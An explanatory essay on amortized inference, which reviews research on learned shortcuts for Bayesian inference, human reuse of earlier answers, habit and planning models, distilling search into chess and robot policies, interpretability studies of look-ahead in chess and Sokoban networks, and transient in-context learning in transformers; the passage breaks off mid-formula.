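Inference means working out what is probably true from what we can observe. In a made-up example, 20% of patients who come in coughing have flu and 80% have a cold. Fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 5% of colds. Of 100 coughing patients, 16 have flu with a fever and 4 have a cold with a fever, so a patient with a fever has flu with probability 16/20, or 80%.

Researchers write this probability as p(z|x), where x is the problem (a cough and a fever) and z is a possible answer (flu). The calculation is easy with two possible answers, but when many illnesses can occur together, a program can't check every combination. Instead, it might draw thousands of random samples or improve a guess step by step. It then starts from scratch for the next patient. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such methods memoryless, because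 answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different questions.

Amortized inference replaces this repeated work with a learned function, q(z|x), usually a neural network, that maps the symptoms directly to a probability for each illness. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing means gradually writing off the initial cost of an asset, which corresponds here to training.

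To train the function, we need a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x) = Σ p(z|x) log[p(z|x)/q(z|x)]

The sum runs over all the possible answers. For the patient with a fever, D is 0 if the network gives flu the correct probability of 80%, 0.19 if it gives 50%, and 0.43 if it gives 99%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of D as small as possible over the problems it is given. The researchers don't need to know p(z|x) in advance. They can simulate patients by picking an illness and generating symptoms for it, then train the network to predict the illness from the symptoms.

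*Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews neural networks that estimate the parameters of statistical models. The networks took between a few minutes and a few hours to train, and were then typically at least a hundred times faster than classical methods. This speed is useful for data like that from a NASA satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own carbon dioxide estimate.

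### Why rare problems get worse answers

A perfect function would match p(z|x) on every problem. Real networks have limited capacity and training, so they make some errors, and minimizing average loss pushes those errors towards rare problems.

Suppose 99% of patients have ordinary winter illnesses and 1% have just returned from the tropics. A change to the weights lowers D by 0.1 for the ordinary patients but raises it by 5 for the travelers. The average falls by 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.049, so training favors the change even though it makes the network much worse for travelers. Problems that never appear in training don't affect the average, so the network's answers to them could be almost anything.

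Some of the error, even on the cases the network trained on, comes from fitting one function to every case instead of finding the best answer to each case separately. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this the amortization gap. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) distinguishes it from the additional error on new cases, which appears even when they are of the same kind as the training cases.

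Computing each answer afresh can help most with unfamiliar problems. In *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024), systems that relied less on amortization generalized better to unfamiliar inputs but were considerably slower. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) combines a network's fast answers with slower sampling. The program accepts the network's answer if it passes a set of checks, tries to correct it if it doesn't, and runs sampling only when the correction fails. Sampling for every dataset in the experiments would have taken about ten days on a graphics processor.

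### People reuse earlier answers

Gershman and Goodman tested whether people also reuse earlier inferences. They told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top had a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70% chance if their superior defected and a 30% chance if their superior stayed loyal.

People estimated how likely a mid-ranking officer was to defect, given what that officer's two subordinates had done. A harder question was how likely the general was to defect, given what the same two subordinates and another mid-ranking officer had done. If all three defected, the correct answers were 84% for the officer above the two subordinates and 80% for the general. Someone who wrongly answered 70% to the easier question and reused that answer in the harder one would say 76% for the general.

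When people answered the easier question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (r = 0.28). This effect was modest, accounting for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was not significant when the easier question came last (r = −0.11). People's answers to the easier question also didn't predict their responses to a matching question whose easier part they had never seen. In a second experiment, with 134 people, those who had already answered the easier question answered the harder one faster than the matching question.

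Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) found stronger carry-over in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*. They asked 84 people to imagine a photo containing an object such as a table, and to estimate the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some people saw typical examples in the question ("a chair, a computer, a curtain"), which raised their estimates. Others saw unlikely ones ("a cannon, a cow, a canoe"), which lowered them. Everyone then estimated the probability of an object beginning with C or R, without examples. People who had seen the unlikely examples still gave lower estimates, but the typical examples had no lasting effect.

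The participants might simply have stayed close to the last number they gave. A second experiment, with 80 people, makes this less likely. Sometimes the second question included the original letter ("C or R"), so people could reuse their first answer, and sometimes it didn't ("T or R"). Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.41 when people could reuse the first answer, but only 0.15 when they couldn't. People also had to remember some digits during one of the two questions. When this was the second question, they remembered the digits better if they could reuse their first answer, as we would expect if reuse saved effort.

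Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that people store their final estimate rather than all the objects they thought of. The carry-over was strongest when people had to remember digits during the first question, which probably made them think of fewer objects. If they had stored all those objects, having fewer of them should have weakened the carry-over. The final estimate is more biased when people have considered fewer objects, which would explain why the carry-over was stronger.

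This is close to Logan's instance theory, in which people remember answers to particular problems, but a trained network can also answer problems it wasn't trained on. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) describes amortization in neural networks as a distributed way of storing and reusing earlier results.

### The break-even point

How often a problem must recur before storing its answer saves computation depends on how much computation it takes to search for the answer, to train a stored response, and to use that response. Suppose search takes 1,000 units per problem, training a stored response takes 50,000, and each use of it takes 10. After n problems, search has used 1,000n units and the stored response has used 50,000 + 10n. Each use saves 990 units, so the stored response takes less computation overall once n passes 50,000/990, or about 50.5, which means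 from the 51st problem onward.

Stored answers may also be worse than computed ones, or cover only some of the problems. We can include both in a general formula:

n > T / [c(S − U − L)]

T is the effort of training, S the effort of a search, U the effort of using a stored response, L the loss of quality in the same units, and c the share of problems that stored responses cover. The other problems still need search.

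| What stored responses offer | Average saving per problem | Storing pays from |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, no loss of quality | 990 | 51st problem |
| Full coverage, 200 units of quality lost per answer | 790 | 64th problem |
| One problem in ten covered, same loss of quality | 79 | 633rd problem |

In this example, narrow coverage delays the break-even point much more than moderately worse answers do. If the program also has to try the stored response on every problem to find out whether it applies, each search takes another 10 units, and storing becomes worthwhile only from the 715th problem. If each stored answer loses 990 or more units of quality, storing is never worthwhile.

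The formula assumes that the correct answers stay the same. If they changed every 40 problems, even a stored response that covered everything perfectly would be out of date before it had saved as much work as it took to learn. Varied mapping has the same problem. Statisticians face a similar one when they change a model's assumptions and have to retrain the network that goes with it. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a single network, CogFormerV2, on many versions of models of decision-making.

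People may also need less extra effort for training than the example suggests, because each problem they solve by search is also practice. Some training also happens before anyone asks a question. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes a loose analogy with AI models, in which a short correct answer draws on work done in training, while long reasoning uses more computation on every query.

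### Planning, habit and uncertainty

The same trade-off applies to choosing actions. A planner works out where each action would lead and how good the result would be. A habit system stores a value for each action in each situation and looks it up. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain has both systems and, for each action, uses the more certain of the two values.

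Daw and colleagues modeled rats that press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because once the planner has learned that the magazine contains food and that pressing the lever delivers it, it can combine the two facts immediately. The habit system instead updates the lever's value from the stored value of entering the magazine, so the lever's value takes more trials to reflect what the rat learns about the food. But searching through possible futures is demanding, and they assume that each step adds some error, which looking up a stored value avoids.

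The table illustrates the rule with made-up uncertainties. Each step of planning adds 0.01 to the planner's uncertainty about what it has learned.

| Training | Action | Planner | Habit system | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Press lever, two steps from food | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 | 0.08 | Planner |
| Extensive | Press lever, two steps from food | 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 | 0.02 | Habit system |
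| Extensive | Enter magazine, one step from food | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | 0.02 | Planner |

This explains why rats often keep pressing a lever after extensive training even when they no longer want the food. The lever's stored value doesn't change until they have new experience of pressing it. Some evidence suggests that entering the magazine remains sensitive to the food's value, as the last row predicts. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, they get less experience of each. In the model, this hurts the habit system more than the planning system, so planning stays in control. Real rats also remain sensitive to the food's value in this case.

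The theory depends heavily on planning adding error at each step. Without that error, the planner's estimates would remain more certain no matter how long training lasted. The evidence that longer training creates habits is also much stronger in rats than in people. De Wit and colleagues repeatedly failed to find the effect in people.

### Planning only when it is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain the shift to habit by the time planning takes. In their model, the habit system's stored values show how much the animal could gain by learning an action's true value. The animal plans only if this gain is larger than the reward it would miss while planning:

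expected gain > average reward per second × planning time

For example, suppose an animal estimates from experience that action A is worth 5 units of reward. Its estimate for action B averages 4, because B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. Without planning, the animal chooses A. If planning reveals that B is worth 7, the animal gains 2 by switching, and if B is worth 1, it gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore 1. If the animal usually earns 0.1 units per second and planning takes 2 seconds, it gives up 0.2 units to plan, so planning is worth doing. After more practice, the animal might know that B is worth between 3.5 and 4.5. Planning then cannot change its choice, so the animal skips it.

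This model also explains why having more options slows people down before they have practiced but not after. Early in training, they have to evaluate each option by planning, while later they recall the answer from memory. Similarly, rats at first pause at maze junctions and look back and forth between the paths, but they do this much less after extensive training. The model assumes that planning gives perfect information, which is least realistic when an animal is new to a task and knows too little to plan well.

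### Habits as short descriptions

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) propose that habits are useful because they describe most of an agent's behavior briefly. Suppose someone passes a junction 100 times, turning left 95 times and right five times. Listing every turn takes 100 bits, at one bit each. The rule "always left" might take 5 bits, and identifying each of the five exceptions takes about 7 more, for a total of 40. A complicated rule that predicted every exception might take 60 bits, so the simple rule with a list of exceptions is the shortest description.

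In their model, a default policy π₀ plays the part of the simple rule, and a control policy π chooses the actions. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. Training maximizes

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the length of the default policy's description, and L(π|π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. λ sets how much brevity matters compared with reward.

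Moskovitz and colleagues used one neural network for the control policy and another for the default policy. Both had the same structure and input, but noise in the default network's connections limited how much information it could hold. In a navigation task with two possible goals, the default network learned to ignore the cue that showed the current goal. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake, often heading for familiar destinations instead of the one they were told to find.

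The model also develops habits. After longer training with reward, the agent took longer to stop responding once reward no longer depended on its response. The default policy had come to favor the response, and the objective penalizes the control policy for departing from the default.

Unlike the stored answers in the break-even calculation, the default policy doesn't save any computation, because both networks run at every step. Its benefit is in learning. An agent trained to keep its default policy simple learned new goals in the same maze more quickly. This is compatible with the poor generalization of amortized inference, because the maze was familiar and the control policy could still depart from the default. Neither condition holds for a network that has to answer unfamiliar problems without any further computation.

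The model's simulations reproduce broad patterns from several kinds of experiment, but they don't show that the brain minimizes description length. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar penalty, but has a single network produce both kinds of behavior from an internal "intention". The network draws this intention without regard to any goal when behavior is habitual, and searches for one that fits the current goal when behavior is goal-directed.

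### Does planning stop, or is it only overruled?

These theories differ on what happens to planning during a practiced task. In Daw and colleagues' model, the planner keeps calculating, but the habit system controls behavior whenever its estimates are more certain. In Keramati and colleagues' model, planning runs only when it is worth the time. In Moskovitz and colleagues' model, the control policy always runs and always determines the final action, although that action usually matches the default.

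Keramati and colleagues argue that a planner that never stops can't explain why responses get faster with practice, because the brain would still have to wait for the planner's estimate before comparing it with the habit system's. They also note that activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate nucleus to motor areas as a movement becomes well practiced. Both observations favor their view but aren't decisive, because the planner might finish sooner with practice, or the brain might act on a high-confidence habit without waiting for the planner, as in Logan's race between memory and calculation.

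Disrupting the prefrontal cortex also doesn't show whether planning stops after practice or the habit system overrules it. Jansma and colleagues found that prefrontal stimulation did less harm after practice, but we would expect this in either case. Even in Moskovitz and colleagues' model, losing the control policy would do little harm on a task where the default is already right.

A better test would be to record from planning regions when planning and habit favor different actions. For example, an overtrained rat might keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If activity in its planning regions still favored stopping, the rat would still be planning, but habit would be controlling its behavior. If the activity favored neither action, planning would probably have stopped. Daw and colleagues discuss recordings from overtrained monkeys, but the results were ambiguous, partly because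 some features of the task favored habit and others planning.

Rats seem to keep the ability to plan after overtraining, because damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes overtrained rats sensitive to the value of the food again.

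## Do neural networks trained on the results of search still search?

Some networks trained on the results of search do something close to searching. A network trained to reproduce the choices of a game-playing search program can still play well without the program, and in the best-studied case its activity represents moves two or more turns away. Look-ahead has also developed in networks that were never trained to copy a search program. It is harder to show that these networks compare several options, as a search has to.

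### How search trains a network

In Ashby's theory, a slower route through the brain that already produces correct responses trains a faster one. Expert iteration similarly uses a slower program to train a faster one. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which introduced the method, calls these programs the expert and the apprentice. The expert is a tree search, which tries out moves and replies before it chooses. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice and then guides the next search, so the expert improves too. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search finds a strong move for one position but, unlike a network, learns nothing that can carry over to others.

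AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, trains in this way. So does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela works. The network has two outputs, a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. The search visits one new position at a time and uses the predicted result there to update the average for each move that led to it. To decide where to look next, it picks the move with the highest total of

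average result + P√N/(1 + n)

P is the probability the network gives the move, n is how often the search has already visited it, and N is the number of visits to all the moves together. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favors or the search has neglected. (Real programs also multiply it by a constant.)

Here is a made-up position with three legal moves after 25 visits, where a result of 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss:

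| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 16 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| B | 30% | 8 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The next visit goes to B. The network rated A higher, but the positions that follow B have had better values on average. If the averages stay the same, after 100 visits A will have about 30, B 68 and C 2. The program then plays B, and these shares of the visits become the training target for the network.

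The training loss is −Σ v log p, where v is a move's share of the visits and p is the network's probability for it. In this example the loss starts at 1.02. If training changes the network's probabilities to 45%, 50% and 5%, the loss falls to 0.77. Its minimum is 0.70, when the probabilities match the visit shares exactly. Training also moves the predicted result towards the actual result of the game. In the next cycle, the search starts with a higher probability for B, so it can spend more of its visits on what happens after B.

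Visit counts hold more information than the chosen move alone, since they also show that A was a reasonable alternative and C wasn't. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of training to language models and makes a similar point about the evidence a search collects while comparing moves.

### Playing chess with the search switched off

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. They also trained their own networks to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. For each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, Stockfish spent 50 ms estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. Their largest network learned to predict the estimates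 directly, which makes it an example of amortized inference.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, predicted results only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, predicted results only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
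| Network trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the Stockfish network's training data, so memorization can't explain these scores. But search still adds a lot. By the standard Elo formula, Leela's move probabilities alone would score about 4% against Leela with search, and the network trained on Stockfish would score about 9% against Stockfish.

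The network trained on Stockfish reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people tend to resign in lost positions where programs play on, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Most of these "searchless" players still compare the immediate options. The network trained on Stockfish rates every legal move, and the program plays the one rated highest. A program that uses only predicted results has to rate the position after each legal move. Neither builds a search tree beyond those moves. Only the versions that use move probabilities choose in a single pass through the network, and they are the weakest versions of both AlphaZero and Leela.

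Without search, a program can also fail to finish a won game. In one position, a smaller network that the researchers had also trained on Stockfish could force checkmate in three moves or in five. It put both options in its highest category for the chance of winning, so its ratings did not favor the faster one. On the next turn it might switch to a different winning plan, and networks like this can draw or even lose games they should have won. To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning.

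Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that ChessFormer, a newer Leela design, outperforms their networks at a similar size while using less computation.

### Turning a planner into a fast policy

The same approach works for controlling simulated robots. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a sequence of future states, then acts on the first step. This works well but can take over a second per decision. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Habi, a method modeled on how habits form, which converts such planners into fast policies.

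During training, one network takes the current situation and the planner's chosen action and compresses them into a short code. A second network gets only the situation and learns to produce a similar code. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two codes, which is also commonly used in amortized inference. After training, the second network's code is enough to produce an action without the planner.

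The table compares Habi's policies with Diffusion Veteran, one of the best planners, on four groups of tasks. Speeds are in decisions per second on a laptop processor.

| Tasks | Planner's score | Fast policy's score | Planner's speed | Fast policy's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 83.5 | 89.2 | 7.5 | 1,329.7 |
| Kitchen tasks | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 385.7 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 83.2 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 908.3 |
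| Simple mazes | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,532.6 |

The fast policies lost little or no performance, but they still compared some options. For each decision, they generate five candidate actions, and another network, the critic, picks the one it rates highest. When Lu and colleagues removed this step, scores fell by about 2% in three of the groups and by 18.5% in the mazes with the four-legged robot. Almost all of that larger drop came from one maze, where the score fell from 65.2 to 3.8. In two of the other three mazes, the score rose slightly. A small comparison among actions therefore replaced the much longer process of planning a whole route, and it was essential in only one task. The experiments tested the policies in the environments they had trained for, so the results don't show how well a compiled policy would perform in a new one.

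Language models could be trained in a similar way. Developers could let a model work through problems step by step in writing, keep only the final answers, and train the model to give those answers immediately. Correct answers wouldn't show whether the model had learned a shortcut or was still carrying out some of the same steps internally. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, which they have done most thoroughly with networks trained on board games and puzzles.

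### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela that gives move probabilities, with the search switched off. This network had learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It passes each position through 15 layers once and keeps a separate set of activity values for each of the 64 squares.

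Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The rook's move is the third, because the researchers count each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, something in it should represent the rook's move to h4 while the network is still choosing the knight move.

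They tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one in which the best move was different, then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. If this changes the network's preferred move, that square carried information that mattered for the choice. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

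One route by which this information reaches the first move is through attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head often linked the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that single link to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Blocking what these heads carried away from the third move's square had an effect at least that large in 60% of the puzzles tested. In the example, this would hide that a rook on h4 gives checkmate.

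Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model meant to read a specific piece of information from a network's activity. It identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network uses future moves to choose the current one, at least in hard puzzles. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say they examined only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

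In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information in the network about the player's later moves as far as the seventh, though it was much weaker by then. Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each leading to a different third move. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network favor the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in which the network recognizes two familiar attacks and each adds support for its own first move.

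### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's final output stage to its earlier layers, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the solution appeared in a middle layer but was gone by the end. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects.

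The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favor safe positions, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This figure alone doesn't show that the look-ahead had been right, because pushing a network towards aggressive play would probably help with sacrifices even without look-ahead. Together with the other tests, though, it makes it likely that the look-ahead conflicted with the preference for safe positions.

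Daw and colleagues similarly proposed that the brain continues planning while a stored response controls behavior. We can observe both at once in this network. Its other output, the predicted result, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of the puzzles. A full search would also have put almost all its visits on the solution, so training on search results had not fully taught the network to choose the moves that search would choose.

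### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's network learned from search, so its look-ahead might be an imitation of that search. Networks that play Sokoban show that look-ahead can develop without any search to imitate. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and carries its activity over to the next step. It learns by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in search program or a model of how boxes move.

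Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs map the network's plan. The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. The plan also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

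To check that the network used this plan, the researchers changed the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level using that route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

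| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, with 24,000 examples from difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the network did in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. Changing the player's planned route worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the more generous count. These rates for the player's route are far below those in the other experiment, probably because the route matters only while the player isn't pushing a box, and that experiment's hand-built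 levels gave the player a long walk before it reached one.

The network even gained extra time to plan by walking in circles. These detours reduced its reward, but they mostly happened in the first few steps of a level, before its plan was ready. When the researchers made it wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. Rats that pause and look both ways at a maze junction may also be gaining time to plan.

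### Does the network compare its options?

Reading a future move from a network's activity doesn't show that the network searched for it. Suppose a knight sacrifice on g6 appeared so often in training that the position now activates the whole sequence, including a later rook move to h4. A probe could then read the rook move from the network's activity. Patching the activity at h4 could also change the first move, if the network used that part of the pattern to choose it. But the network would have considered only one option, much as a chess player can recognize a standard checkmate without comparing other moves.

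Evidence of search would have to include at least two candidate plans, some measure of how good each one is, and a choice that depends on that measure. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for all of this in the Sokoban network in 2024. They saw the network drop one plan for another, but never found two competing plans at the same time or a value attached to each. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refined a single plan without searching.

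A year later, a team with several of the same members traced the network's connections and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found 59 channels in which high activity on a square means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

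Certain connections extend each route a square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can develop. If a box has two possible routes, both become active and each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression.

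This fairly clearly meets the first and third requirements, since there are two candidate routes and they compete. The network's measure of each route's quality seems much cruder. Each step during training slightly reduced the network's reward, yet the activity along a route doesn't represent its length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner and so gain strength first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The process is closer to the race in Logan's instance theory than to a chess program that calculates a score for every line of play.

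Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, because it has a planning process and something that works like an internal measure of value. This is reasonable if search can include competition between partial plans, but the case is weaker if search requires scoring each plan by its predicted outcome. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately, so the mechanisms aren't an accident of one training run. But the DRC's layout matches the Sokoban grid square by square, and it can run for as many steps as it needs, both of which probably make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a more general network would learn to plan in a more general environment.

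In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also tracked how the benefit of extra computation changed during training, measured by how many more levels the network solved when it had time to compute before its first move. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it stayed level on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect the network had learned better rules of thumb for when to take extra time on the medium puzzles, so being made to wait helped less.

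## Does in-context learning fade as training continues?

In small transformers, in-context learning often appears early in training and then fades, although some kinds of training data make it last. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. In-context learning lets it use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, if the prompt shows that a new symbol means 7, the network can answer 7 immediately. In-weights learning instead stores the association in the weights over many training steps.

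The fading of in-context learning is the closest counterpart in neural networks to the effect of practice on people, because a network can start with a flexible strategy and later switch to a stored one.

### Telling the strategies apart

Suppose a network learns to label handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two characters with their labels, then a new drawing of one of them for the network to label. During training, character X always has the label 24 and character Y always has 25. The network can label X correctly by finding it in the prompt and copying its label, or by remembering that X is 24. Its accuracy in training doesn't show which it does, so researchers test it on prompts that never occur in training:

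| Labels in the prompt | Character to label | Answer from the prompt | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | X | 24 | 24 |
| X is 25, Y is 24 (flipped) | X | 25 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 (new labels) | X | 0 | None that helps |
| Y is 25, Z is 26 (X missing) | X | None | 24 |

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first full report of in-context learning fading during training. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had already seen it fade when some training prompts contained no example of the character to label. That was unsurprising, because the network had to memorize labels to answer those prompts. In the 2023 experiments, every training prompt contained three examples of the right character, so the network could always answer by copying their label.

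Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps and found that accuracy on prompts with new labels rose and then fell. The training loss kept decreasing, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading. Training on more characters slowed it, and so did making some characters moderately more common than others. When a few characters dominated the training data, in-context learning never appeared. A penalty on large weights reduced the fading and may have prevented it.

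### What replaces in-context learning

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading in a network small enough to examine in detail. The network had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which pass information between positions in the prompt. It trained on 12,800 character classes with 20 drawings each, and each prompt included two labeled examples.

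Early in training, when the labels were flipped, the network mostly gave the label in the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, it used both the prompt and what it had learned in training, and shifted toward the latter. By the end, it gave the label from training.

But the final network still used the prompt along with its memory of the labels. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. If the label was there but next to the wrong character, the network picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Suppose X was labeled 24 in training, and the prompt shows that Y is 24 and Z is 26, then asks about X. The network answers 24, because it uses memory to choose between the two labels in the prompt. Similarly, a student might recognize a foreign word in a multiple-choice test without being able to recall it. Singh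 and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

Both strategies use the same circuit in the second layer. In-context learning takes two steps:

1. Heads in the first layer copy information about each character to the label that follows it, so the label 24 now carries a trace of X.
2. Heads in the second layer look for the label whose trace matches the character in question, and copy that label to the output.

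In the hybrid strategy, the second step hardly changes, but the first-layer heads stop copying from the preceding character and process each label by itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads learn to give each label a trace of the character it usually belongs to, though they couldn't verify this directly. If so, the label 24 would carry a trace of X wherever it appeared, and the second layer could find it as before.

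There is stronger evidence that the second layer is shared. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning still rose and fell in the same way across those versions, except briefly at the start. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behavior stopped changing.

In Cohen and colleagues' model of the Stroop task, practice strengthens one pathway and leaves the other in place. Here, the attention heads that made in-context learning possible change function, so the old strategy is no longer available.

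### Why the flexible strategy comes first

The network learns in-context learning first, though it later abandons it, partly because it can learn to copy from the prompt sooner than it can learn thousands of associations. Singh and colleagues also found that the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning get started. When they shuffled the labels between prompts, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from the original network.

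That layer might have helped only because it had once been part of in-context learning. To test this, the researchers trained another network on prompts that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it after the network had trained on about 10 million to 32 million prompts. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching this network to ordinary prompts no longer produced in-context learning.

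The stored strategy in this network develops slowly and supplies a part that the flexible strategy needs, whereas the slower route in Ashby's theory trains a faster one.

Singh and colleagues summarize the process in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

(A + μ) × B + kC

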